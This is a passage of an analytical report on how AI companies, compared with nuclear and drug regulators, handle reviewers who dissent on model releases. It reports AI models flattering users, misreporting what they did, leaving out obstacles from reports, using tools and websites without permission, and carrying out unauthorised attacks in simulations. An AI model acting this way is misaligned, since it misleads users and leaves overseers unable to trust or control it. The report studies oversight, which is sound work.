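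Timing is a bigger weakness. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. It must publish a separate risk analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the feedback procedure is written for the regular reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions between reports. An evaluator who objects to a model a week before its release may therefore have no draft report to attach the objection to.

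Anthropic's board and the trust must approve a Risk Report themselves when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk". This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risks. The extra approval is a good safeguard, since any company in a race can make this argument and has a financial interest in believing it.

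OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI doesn't need its board's approval to do this, but it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic also requires outside reviewers to have no financial ties to the company and to publish any disagreement with the report's main claims. The trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so a release could go ahead before they finish. Anthropic wants to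 move towards completing outside reviews before the board completes its own.

### What the two frameworks leave out

The table compares the rules that apply to a reviewer who thinks a model should not be released. "No provision" means the framework doesn't address the point.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | Company experts draft the Risk Report; no separate panel |
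| Who decides? | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can they overrule reviewers? | Yes, and they can decide without the group | Yes, but the board and trust must also approve if marginal risk is a major part of the case |
| Is disagreement recorded? | The group's reasoning is; no provision for individual dissent | Internal feedback goes up with the Risk Report; no provision for a reply |
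| Who sees it? | Leaders see the group's advice; staff can request a summary | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and trust |
| Can a dissenter appeal to the board? | No provision | No provision |
| Does release wait for a dissent to be resolved? | No provision | No provision |
| What is published? | Test results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | Risk Reports with reasons, redacted; outside reviews under the policy |

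OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards on a High-capability model before release, and on a Critical one during development as well. But if reviewers and the chief executive disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate, the chief executive decides and can release the model over the reviewers' objections.

OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but its framework wouldn't require its leaders to publish anything if they shelved a model that the advisory group was willing to release. The FDA's publication duties have the same gap.

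Google DeepMind's internal reviewers have more formal power than OpenAI's group, which can only advise against a release. Under the September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels can go on general release only after an internal governance body approves the written case for its safety.

### Reporting a breach is different from dissenting

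Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a separate channel for staff who think someone has broken the rules. Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach anonymously or under their own names, and can choose who receives the report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the choices must also include a board member.

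Anthropic must investigate reports promptly, record its findings and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that investigators didn't substantiate. In March 2026 Anthropic also announced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

These are decent rules for misconduct, but they don't fit an honest technical disagreement. Suppose an evaluator believes a test badly underestimates how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her colleagues consider the argument and reject it. The chief executive reads both sides and approves the release. If the evaluator reports a breach, an investigator will probably find that everyone followed the procedure and close the case, perhaps without asking whether the test was any good.

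Ellis Unger faced a similar problem when he appealed the eteplirsen decision, because the FDA's board could review only how the dispute was handled. But he had a formal appeal and got a written answer. The AI companies have channels for reporting misconduct but nothing like the NRC's panels for technical objections.

OpenAI's wording is a little broader. Its employees can raise concerns about possible violations of the *Preparedness Framework* "or about its implementation", and a poorly designed test could count as bad implementation. OpenAI promises to investigate possible noncompliance and to correct it where a report is substantiated, but it doesn't promise that anyone with the right expertise will re-examine a scientific judgement.

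The channels for reporting breaches also cover less as the frameworks rely more on judgement. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to bring its own models' risks down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, so an evaluator who thought the safeguards fell short could allege a breach. The version introduced in February 2026 separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues, perhaps rightly, that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. But some objections that used to be about a broken commitment are now about whether the company judged the risks well.

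OpenAI's rules contain a similar grey area. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite in August 2026. On 1 September, in a post that linked to the 2025 update, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. An employee could reasonably have argued that work on Astra should wait for the new rules. But OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, so it would be hard to call this a breach.

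Protection from reprisal follows the same pattern. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against people who report noncompliance, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The NRC's directive protects a dissenter's performance appraisal, but neither framework does. Yet an evaluator who argues against a release in an ordinary meeting may run a greater risk than an anonymous whistleblower, because everyone in the room knows who objected.

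About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside organisation to check whether it followed its main procedures. This check could show whether staff criticism of a Risk Report reached the board, but not whether the criticism was correct, because the policy limits the check to procedure.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has the most specific rules on internal reporting. It bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

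SB 53 can protect employees who report a danger without alleging that anyone broke a rule, so it may cover some technical dissenters whose concerns fall outside a company's channel for reporting breaches. But the danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A reviewer who thinks only that the evidence of safety is too weak to support a release might not meet that threshold. The protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most evaluators, but perhaps not an engineer on another team who spots a flaw in their work.

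Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. They must update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation, and share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least quarterly. The monthly update is more than either framework provides for a dissenter, but it doesn't have to include a technical answer. If a release is days away, it could happen before the officers and directors see the report.

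SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It doesn't require them to record a reviewer's disagreement or explain why they overruled it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting each model's risks. OpenAI describes its written justification as part of its process for meeting the code. The report gives a regulator the company's reasons, which SB 53 requires only in summary. The regulator may still not learn that some of the company's reviewers disagreed.

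The code comes closer than SB 53 to addressing ordinary dissent. Its signs of a healthy "risk culture" include letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, giving those who assess risk enough independence, and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about such risks. These describe good practice, however, and a company could meet them without ever giving a dissenter a written reply. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report infringements of the Act, which again helps mainly when someone has broken a rule.

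New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, focuses on safety frameworks and incident reports. As signed, it left whistleblower protection to the state's general labour law, which covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect workers who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no other law. An evaluator whose warning about such a danger had been overruled could take it to a regulator or to Congress with some protection against being fired. The bill would not require the company to pause the release or answer the warning.

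## GPT-4o, Anthropic's risk report and GPT-6.1 Astra: three AI decisions

Few disagreements about AI releases have become public, and most of the evidence about them comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI was unusually candid about a ChatGPT update in April 2025, admitting that it had gone ahead despite its testers' doubts.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

The update changed GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had launched in ChatGPT a year earlier and revised several times to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the sycophancy got through the company's checks.

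Before an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, along with safety tests that could block a launch. Experts also talked to the model in sessions that staff called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

The automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company's launch process didn't test for it.

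OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for the update, and thought this had probably made the model more agreeable. It also measured such ratings in user trials. A model trained partly to win approval is likely to do well when approval is measured, so the fault that testers had partly noticed may have improved its results.

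OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter post about the withdrawal, so even a few days was long enough for the update to affect a lot of people.

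### Did OpenAI override its testers?

The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials "overrule those vibe checks". That fairly describes the result, but OpenAI didn't say whether any tester had advised against the release. A remark that something feels off could be a serious objection or a passing comment. If nobody recommended holding the update back, this wasn't quite an override in the sense used here.

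A tester who had only a feeling that something was wrong would struggle to fill in a form like the one for an NRC DPO. If OpenAI had required such a form, it might have received no warning. Testers could much more easily have supplied a few conversations that had felt wrong, and someone reading those together might have recognised the problem.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give testers' judgement more weight in final decisions. It said it would treat deception, unreliability and problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and to let users who wanted to give direct feedback try some updates early.

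These are sensible changes, but OpenAI didn't explain how serious a tester's doubts must be to stop a launch, or who would decide. It also didn't promise testers a written answer if it launched despite their doubts.

The company wrote its account after a public embarrassment, so it had some reason to present the decision as an honest mistake. It also had an obvious reason to leave out the testers' doubts but included them anyway, so that part of the account is probably reliable.

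Outsiders still can't tell how many testers had doubts, whether they put them in writing, who approved the launch, or how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI's decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight if testers had doubts about nearly every update, and worse if they rarely complained.

### Two published reviews of one risk report

Anthropic published much more of an internal argument later that year. In October, it finished a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model, that is, of the model acting against people's wishes in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and extended its assessment to Claude Opus 4.1.

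Anthropic asked two groups to review the report and published their assessments alongside its own. One was its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work. The other was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks.

METR received uncensored copies of the report and of a draft of the internal team's review. According to METR's review, Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. This access let METR judge whether the passages missing from the public version would change a reader's mind.

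METR's assessment was also less independent because METR had read the internal review. A concern that appeared in both might have started with Anthropic's team.

Both groups accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but disagreed with some of the arguments for it and questioned the quality of some of the evidence. The staff who wrote the report replied that they largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern, and described some possible improvements in an appendix. Anthropic said more time and discussion might have resolved some of the disagreements, but it didn't want to delay publication until everyone agreed.

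Everyone agreed on the answer for Opus 4, but the disputes over reasoning still mattered because Anthropic planned to use its argument more widely. METR (2025) noted in its summary that the company claimed the assessment would also apply to future models within a specified range. The reviewers' objections mattered more for those models than for Opus 4, because a weak argument that reaches the right answer about one model can be wrong about the next.

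The reviewers could not have stopped a release, because people were already using both models. Anthropic wrote that the report wasn't "load-bearing" under its safety policy, because Opus 4 had not reached the capability level that would have required one. Publishing criticism is easier when the reviewers accept the main conclusion than when they want to cancel next week's launch. Anthropic deserves credit for the pilot, but publishing criticism from reviewers who oppose a launch would be a better test of its openness.

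METR also had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. It acknowledged that its methods at the time would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

Outsiders can compare the final report with both reviews, but they can't read the redacted passages or the interviews, or fully reconstruct what changed between drafts. If a reviewer found a serious mistake in an early draft and Anthropic corrected it, the final documents might not mention it. The NRC's non-concurrence procedure has the same gap.

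### Did Anthropic keep the practice?

Anthropic kept using outside reviewers in 2026, at least for its report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of that report, one dated 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March, and explained in an appendix how its two reviews differ. This partly fixes the problem with the 2025 pilot, because readers can see how METR's opinion changed when Anthropic revised the report.

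METR received a draft of the internal team's review, which shows that the team took part again. METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its February review, METR assessed Anthropic's redaction decisions against four criteria, so readers who can't see the removed text at least have an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic was justified in removing it.

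METR also piloted a broader arrangement with several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks of AI systems that developers use internally. The participating companies had no right to approve its publication, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. A company with a veto can suppress an unwelcome conclusion without answering it. But METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

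### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI published far less about its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Most of the public information comes from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who gave an interview to the Wall Street Journal and a statement to other news organisations.

The Journal first reported the story on 28 September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing of the model, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. It was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. But Jain said it was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had or hadn't done, and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools and services without permission, even when that might be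 unsafe.

OpenAI confirmed the decision later that day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", Jain said in the company's statement.

News organisations described the decision differently. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model. The headline of *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) called it a cancellation and said the model had "lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission". Jain's account supports a charge of dishonesty and perhaps the one about permission, but she didn't describe cheating in the reported parts of her interview.

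"Delay" and "cancel" are both partly accurate descriptions of what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to use the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November.

### Who decided, and whether anyone disagreed

Jain explained the decision, but neither her published comments nor the news reports named the person who made it. It isn't clear that the decision went through OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because that group mainly judges dangerous capabilities, while Jain described problems with honesty and obedience.

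The reports also don't say how many researchers raised concerns or whether they all wanted to stop the release. From what is public, everyone who saw the test results may have agreed within an hour, or the researchers may have argued for weeks with colleagues who wanted to launch in October. It is also possible that some evaluators thought the model was safe enough and lost the argument. In that case, OpenAI's leaders would have overridden some of their reviewers by restricting a product, as Høeg did when she held up Tzield.

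The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o withdrawal to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. It is weaker evidence of whether the company now trusts its testers' instincts. In 2025 the testers had only an impression, and the measurements contradicted it. This time poor test results supported the researchers' case, which made it much easier to accept.

Commercial pressure makes it more credible that OpenAI's concerns were genuine. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson reported that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He also pointed to signs that investors disliked talk of safety problems, which counts against the theory that OpenAI was seeking publicity.

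But OpenAI also faced pressure not to release. According to Beaumont, it had paused training of its most advanced models the previous week, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. These circumstances might have made it easier to give up a release, and outsiders can't separate the effect of the test results from that of the bad publicity.

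Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be making it alone. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A government reviewer might have left a file like the ones the FDA publishes when it approves a drug, though it wouldn't necessarily have made a better decision.

### What the next model can and can't reveal

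On the day OpenAI shelved the model, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In these guidelines, the company argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has not released much documentation of that kind for GPT-6.1 Astra. The recent publications on its *Deployment safety* page include a report on GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model, but none on Astra.

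In its report on GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) examined at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI wrote that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That sounds close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may have been much milder. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's test results, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI had mostly fixed the problem or had become more willing to accept it.

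GPT-6 Astra may also be a poor standard for comparison, because a new model could match it and still have serious faults. Jackson cited a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, published on the day of the shelving, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware of being in a simulation, so the results may not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

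Outside testers left a clearer record of one problem with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. In one test, an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

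Versions with the full safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the change repaired one layer of protection and probably didn't save the public from an imminent danger. There is also no sign that OpenAI disputed the finding. But readers can see what the testers found, when they had access and what OpenAI changed. OpenAI could publish the same basic facts about GPT-6.1 Astra without revealing much about how it builds its models.

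## What the cases share, and how far dissent predicts a bad decision

The table lists the AI cases alongside the nuclear and drug cases. In the COVID-19 vaccine and Tzield cases, the dissenters wanted the FDA to approve a product, or to approve it for more people. In the other cases, dissenters doubted that a product was safe, that it worked, or that the argument for it was sound.

| Case | Who dissented, when and how | Did the decision wait? | Who overruled them | Reasons written at the time? | What became public | Later evidence |
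|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2001 | Three NRC staff, in a vote before the decision | No | Samuel Collins | No, a year later | Investigators' reports and Long's memo | Badly corroded lid, no accident |
| Diablo Canyon, 2013–14 | Michael Peck, in a non-concurrence, then a DPO and appeal | No, the plant kept running | NRC managers, then the executive director | Yes | The file, after press reports | Nothing that settles which rules applied |
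| NuScale, 2020 | Shanlai Lu before approval (non-concurrence), John Ma after it (DPO) | Unclear for Lu, no for Ma | NRC managers | Yes | Files, partly redacted | None, as no plant exists |
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | Ellis Unger and the review team, in reviews before approval, then an appeal | Yes, until the appeal ended | Janet Woodcock | Yes | Reviews, memos and appeal | Trial of two related drugs missed its main goal |
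| Aducanumab, 2021 | Statisticians in reviews and meetings, advisory committee by vote, all before approval | No | Patrizia Cavazzoni | Yes | Reviews and memos, later House documents | Similar drugs slowed decline slightly |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2025 | FDA reviewers, in reviews before the decisions | One was delayed, for unexplained reasons | Vinay Prasad | Yes | Reviews and override memos | Depends on trials the FDA requested |
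| Tzield, 2025–26 | FDA reviewers, in reviews and council meetings | Approval was seven weeks late | Tracy Beth Høeg, until her successor reversed her | No | Successor's memo | Confirmatory trial due in 2029 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Some testers, in remarks before release | No | OpenAI, no name given | None published | OpenAI's account, after the withdrawal | Flattering model, withdrawn within days |
| Anthropic's risk report, 2025 | Internal team and METR, in reviews after release | No, the models were in use | Nobody, as they accepted the conclusion | Yes, a reply | Report, reviews and reply, redacted | None public |
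| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers, during testing | OpenAI dropped the release | Nobody, as far as is known | Brief statement | Statement and interview | None possible without a release |

Decisions rarely waited for a dissent. The clearest exception is eteplirsen, which the FDA approved only after the commissioner had ruled on Unger's appeal.

Events quickly supported two of the dissents, both informal: a show of hands over Davis-Besse and some testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off. Peck and Unger argued their cases in far more detail, but the evidence on their claims is still incomplete years later. This doesn't mean informal dissents are more reliable, because some claims are easier to check than others. Inspectors could look inside Davis-Besse within three months, but no inspection can show which earthquake rules a licence requires.

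Several of the disputes were about how much proof to demand. At Davis-Besse, the NRC wanted proof before ordering a shutdown but could get it only by shutting the plant down, which GAO called a Catch-22. The eteplirsen dispute was about how much dystrophin was enough. Later discoveries about a product can't fully settle such a dispute, because each side can still argue that its standard was right given what people knew at the time.

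Overruled dissenters sometimes prevailed on part of their argument. When John Ma appealed over NuScale's building, the NRC's executive director for operations ordered an evaluation of how engineers had averaged the stresses in the structure. According to Ma's *Respond and Request to EDO* (2022), the first panel and the office head had not considered that issue.

In 2017 another NRC dissenter lost, although the review panel accepted much more of his argument. An emergency diesel generator had exploded at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, whose licence let a reactor run for only 10 days with one of its two generators out of action. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then 62. Troy Pruett, who oversaw the agency's inspectors in that region, filed differing professional opinions (DPOs) against both extensions. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) goes through the panel's 18 observations.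 The panel found that NRC staff had not independently checked the owner's risk calculations before the first extension, and had departed from guidance that set a 14-day limit. It also saw no difference between this request and one from another plant that the agency had refused. A majority of the panel still supported the extensions.

Lochbaum, a longtime critic of the NRC, could not understand how the panel got from its observations to its conclusion. The observations and the conclusion are compatible, because a badly justified decision can still be acceptable. "The dissenter was right" and "the decision was wrong" are therefore separate claims.

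### A worked example

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 approvals and 50 of them are bad, meaning the agency would have refused them if it had known all the facts. Reviewers dissent on 40% of the bad approvals and 8% of the good ones. In this invented example, the reviewers are fairly capable, since they are five times as likely to object to a bad approval as to a good one.

The reviewers dissent on 20 bad approvals and 76 good ones, so an approval with a dissent has a 21% chance (20 in 96) of being bad. Of the 904 approvals without a dissent, 30 (3.3%) are bad.

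An approval with a dissent is therefore about six times as likely to be bad as one without, yet 79% of the dissents are mistaken. Good approvals outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of mistaken objections produces many of them. A dissent alone doesn't show that a decision was wrong, but a manager who ignores dissents for that reason loses the chance to catch 20 of the 50 bad approvals. Investigating every dissent would take about five reviews for each bad approval found, which is worthwhile if a bad approval could kill people.

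The result depends heavily on how common bad approvals are. If 200 of the 1,000 were bad, the same reviewers would dissent on 80 bad approvals and 64 good ones, and 56% of their dissents would be right. A dissent therefore deserves more weight on a close decision than on a routine one, provided the reviewers are about as accurate on both, which they may not be.

Fear of reprisal can change the result in several ways, depending on whom it silences:

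| Effect of fear | Dissents | Bad approvals among them | Bad approvals where nobody dissented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 20 (21%) | 30 of 904 (3.3%) |
| Halves dissents on bad approvals | 86 | 10 (12%) | 40 of 914 (4.4%) |
| Halves all dissents | 48 | 10 (21%) | 40 of 952 (4.2%) |
| Removes a quarter of dissents on bad approvals and three quarters of those on good ones | 34 | 15 (44%) | 35 of 966 (3.6%) |

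Fear could suppress dissent only on bad approvals if managers push hardest for the approvals with the weakest evidence. If it halves those dissents and leaves the others unchanged, a dissent raises the probability that an approval is bad less than threefold. Managers would find that nearly nine in ten dissents were mistaken and might take the next one less seriously, which would give staff even less reason to speak up.

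The last row describes an agency where people object only when they are very sure. Its managers might be proud of how often the dissenters are right and not notice that five more bad approvals went through unopposed. NRC (2014) describes a survey in which 18% of NRC staff worried that using the DPO process could affect their careers and 46% were unsure. Nobody knows whether the people deterred by this worry would have been right.

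When formal dissent is very rare, its absence is almost no evidence that a decision was good. The NRC's figure in Nuclear News is ten or fewer dissents a year among thousands of decisions, or at most about five per 1,000. If 50 of those 1,000 decisions were bad and each of the five dissents correctly identified a different one, the share of bad decisions would fall only from 5% overall to 4.5% among those without a dissent.

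### Why nobody knows the real rates

The FDA's published files would allow a rough test. MacGregor and colleagues counted the disagreements in 174 approvals but did not examine what happened to the drugs afterwards. Someone could compare the outcomes of the 12 drugs that reviewers disagreed about approving with those of the other 162. At the rates in the worked example, two or three of the 12 approvals would be bad, as would about five of the other 162. With numbers that small, a single bad outcome due to chance could change the result considerably.

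*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, describes a study by Carpenter and colleagues, who found that FDA approvals bunched up just before the agency's deadlines and that this was associated with more safety problems later. Because the study started from approvals in general, it avoids the main problem with famous cases, which is that people usually start from a disaster and look back for a warning.

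The Los Angeles Times (2000) listed several such disasters. In February 2000 the FDA approved Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, over a medical officer's emphatic warnings. The drug came off the market that November after reports linked it to five deaths. The diet pill Redux, which the FDA approved against an advisory committee's vote, lasted 17 months before doctors found damaged heart valves in patients. These cases show that overruled experts can be right about serious dangers, but not how often they are, because a list of failures leaves out every drug that caused no trouble after the FDA approved it over similar warnings. The ten cases in the table have a similar bias, since most became well known because something went wrong or a senior official intervened.

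Surveys of dissenters can be selective too. The NRC surveyed only the 12 DPO filers who still worked there, which excluded those who had left the agency, perhaps unhappily. Nine replied, and seven of the nine said the process had added value to the final decision.

Many wrong decisions have no visible consequences. When an agency wrongly refuses a drug, nobody sees the patients it would have helped, and a reactor that is wrongly allowed to run will almost certainly not have an accident. The NRC estimated that the cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse had a 1 in 18,500 chance per year of causing core damage. Even if the true risk had been ten times as high, the plant would have had a better than 99.9% chance of getting through a year without such damage. A decade without an accident is therefore only weak evidence that someone who warned of one was wrong.

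Experts may disagree about who was right even when the evidence is public. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space* argues that the FDA's statistical review of aducanumab, the main written dissent, got several key inferences wrong. The article also faults the clinical reviewers for playing down the failed trial.

A dissent can also prevent the outcome it warned about. Suppose that in the worked example managers accept half of the 20 correct dissents and refuse to approve those products. They override the remaining 86 dissents, of which 10, or 12%, concern bad approvals. The figure was the same when half of the correct dissenters were too afraid to speak. So if most of the dissents an agency overrides turn out to be mistaken, its staff may be afraid to speak, or its managers may be acting on many of the correct dissents.

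The closest figure to a success rate comes from a panel that reviewed the NRC's dissent programme in 2002. Five managers and a union representative read all 47 formal dissents that the agency had received and processed since 1994, looking for filers who deserved recognition. They found 13 (28%) and judged that the agency had already adequately recognised six of them (NRC, 2002). Of the other seven, the panel recommended awards for two, whose dissents had changed and improved regulatory decisions.

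The panel considered each dissent's effect on the agency's work as well as its quality and importance, so the 28% does not measure how many dissenters were right. A correct dissent that managers ignored might not have qualified. The figure does suggest that a good share of formal dissents were useful, even in the judgement of a group made up mostly of managers.

### Experiments on groups that disagree

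Psychologists can avoid some of these problems by giving groups a task with a known answer. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers divided up the information so that each student saw all of the best candidate's faults but only three of the strengths. A group could find the right answer only by pooling what its members knew.

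The researchers then formed groups according to the students' first choices. When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the best one. When members disagreed but none preferred the best candidate, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose correctly. When one member preferred the best candidate, 26 of 42 groups (62%) chose correctly.

So dissent seemed to help even when every dissenter was wrong, although the difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes rather than 15 and brought up more of the information they had. If this happens among expert reviewers too, a mistaken objection can lead them to a different problem nobody had noticed, and a count of correct and mistaken dissents would not capture that benefit.

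Earlier experiments found less benefit from disagreement. Stasser and Titus (1985) found none in a similar task. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (2001), Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues had groups of three choose a professor from three candidates. Half of the groups chose correctly when each member initially preferred a different candidate, compared with only 5% when a single member dissented. This may be largely because, with three different preferences, one member always started with the right answer.

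The students in the pilot experiment also had to decide unanimously, so the majority had to persuade a dissenter or give way. Woodcock and Prasad didn't have to do either.

Research on companies suggests the opposite. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on top managers' disagreements about strategy and concluded that these disagreements damaged relationships, disrupted the exchange of information and worsened company results. However, a dispute about a company's direction differs from one about whether a trial succeeded, and companies may argue more because they are already struggling.

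Dissent may help only while people keep sharing what they know, which would help reconcile the two sets of findings. The students who disagreed talked for longer, whereas the executives communicated less well. The aducanumab review was more like the executives' disputes, as the statisticians gradually dropped out of the work.

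## A dissent procedure for an AI release, worked through

A written procedure can keep dissenting reviewers involved until someone answers their objections. The example below shows how an AI company might run one. The company, its staff and its test results are imaginary, but most of the steps have a precedent at the NRC or the FDA.

The company plans to release a model in ten business days. Customers will use it through the company's servers, where a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Testers sent 400 dangerous requests, and 8 of them (2%) got a harmful answer. The company's limit is 5%, so the safeguards team reported that the protection was adequate.

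One evaluator disagrees because every test was a single message in English, and an attacker could spread a request over a long conversation. She tried 40 such conversations and got a harmful answer in 9 (22.5%). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 38%, but even 12% is more than twice the limit.

### Existing proposals

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most direct adaptation of the NRC's DPO procedure to AI. It considers a US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks, and recommends a three-person panel, perhaps of internal auditors, with a right of appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted the panel to resolve disputes because leaders would have little obligation to respond if it only reported them.

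*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Companies would disclose notable disagreements about the results. In the paper's sample text, three of the eight members of an imaginary team dispute a model's risk rating. Three outside experts study the dispute for three days and back the majority by two to one. The chief executive and the safety chief then take two days to decide. They keep the rating but add monitoring and an earlier re-evaluation.

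*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship.

### The evaluator's review

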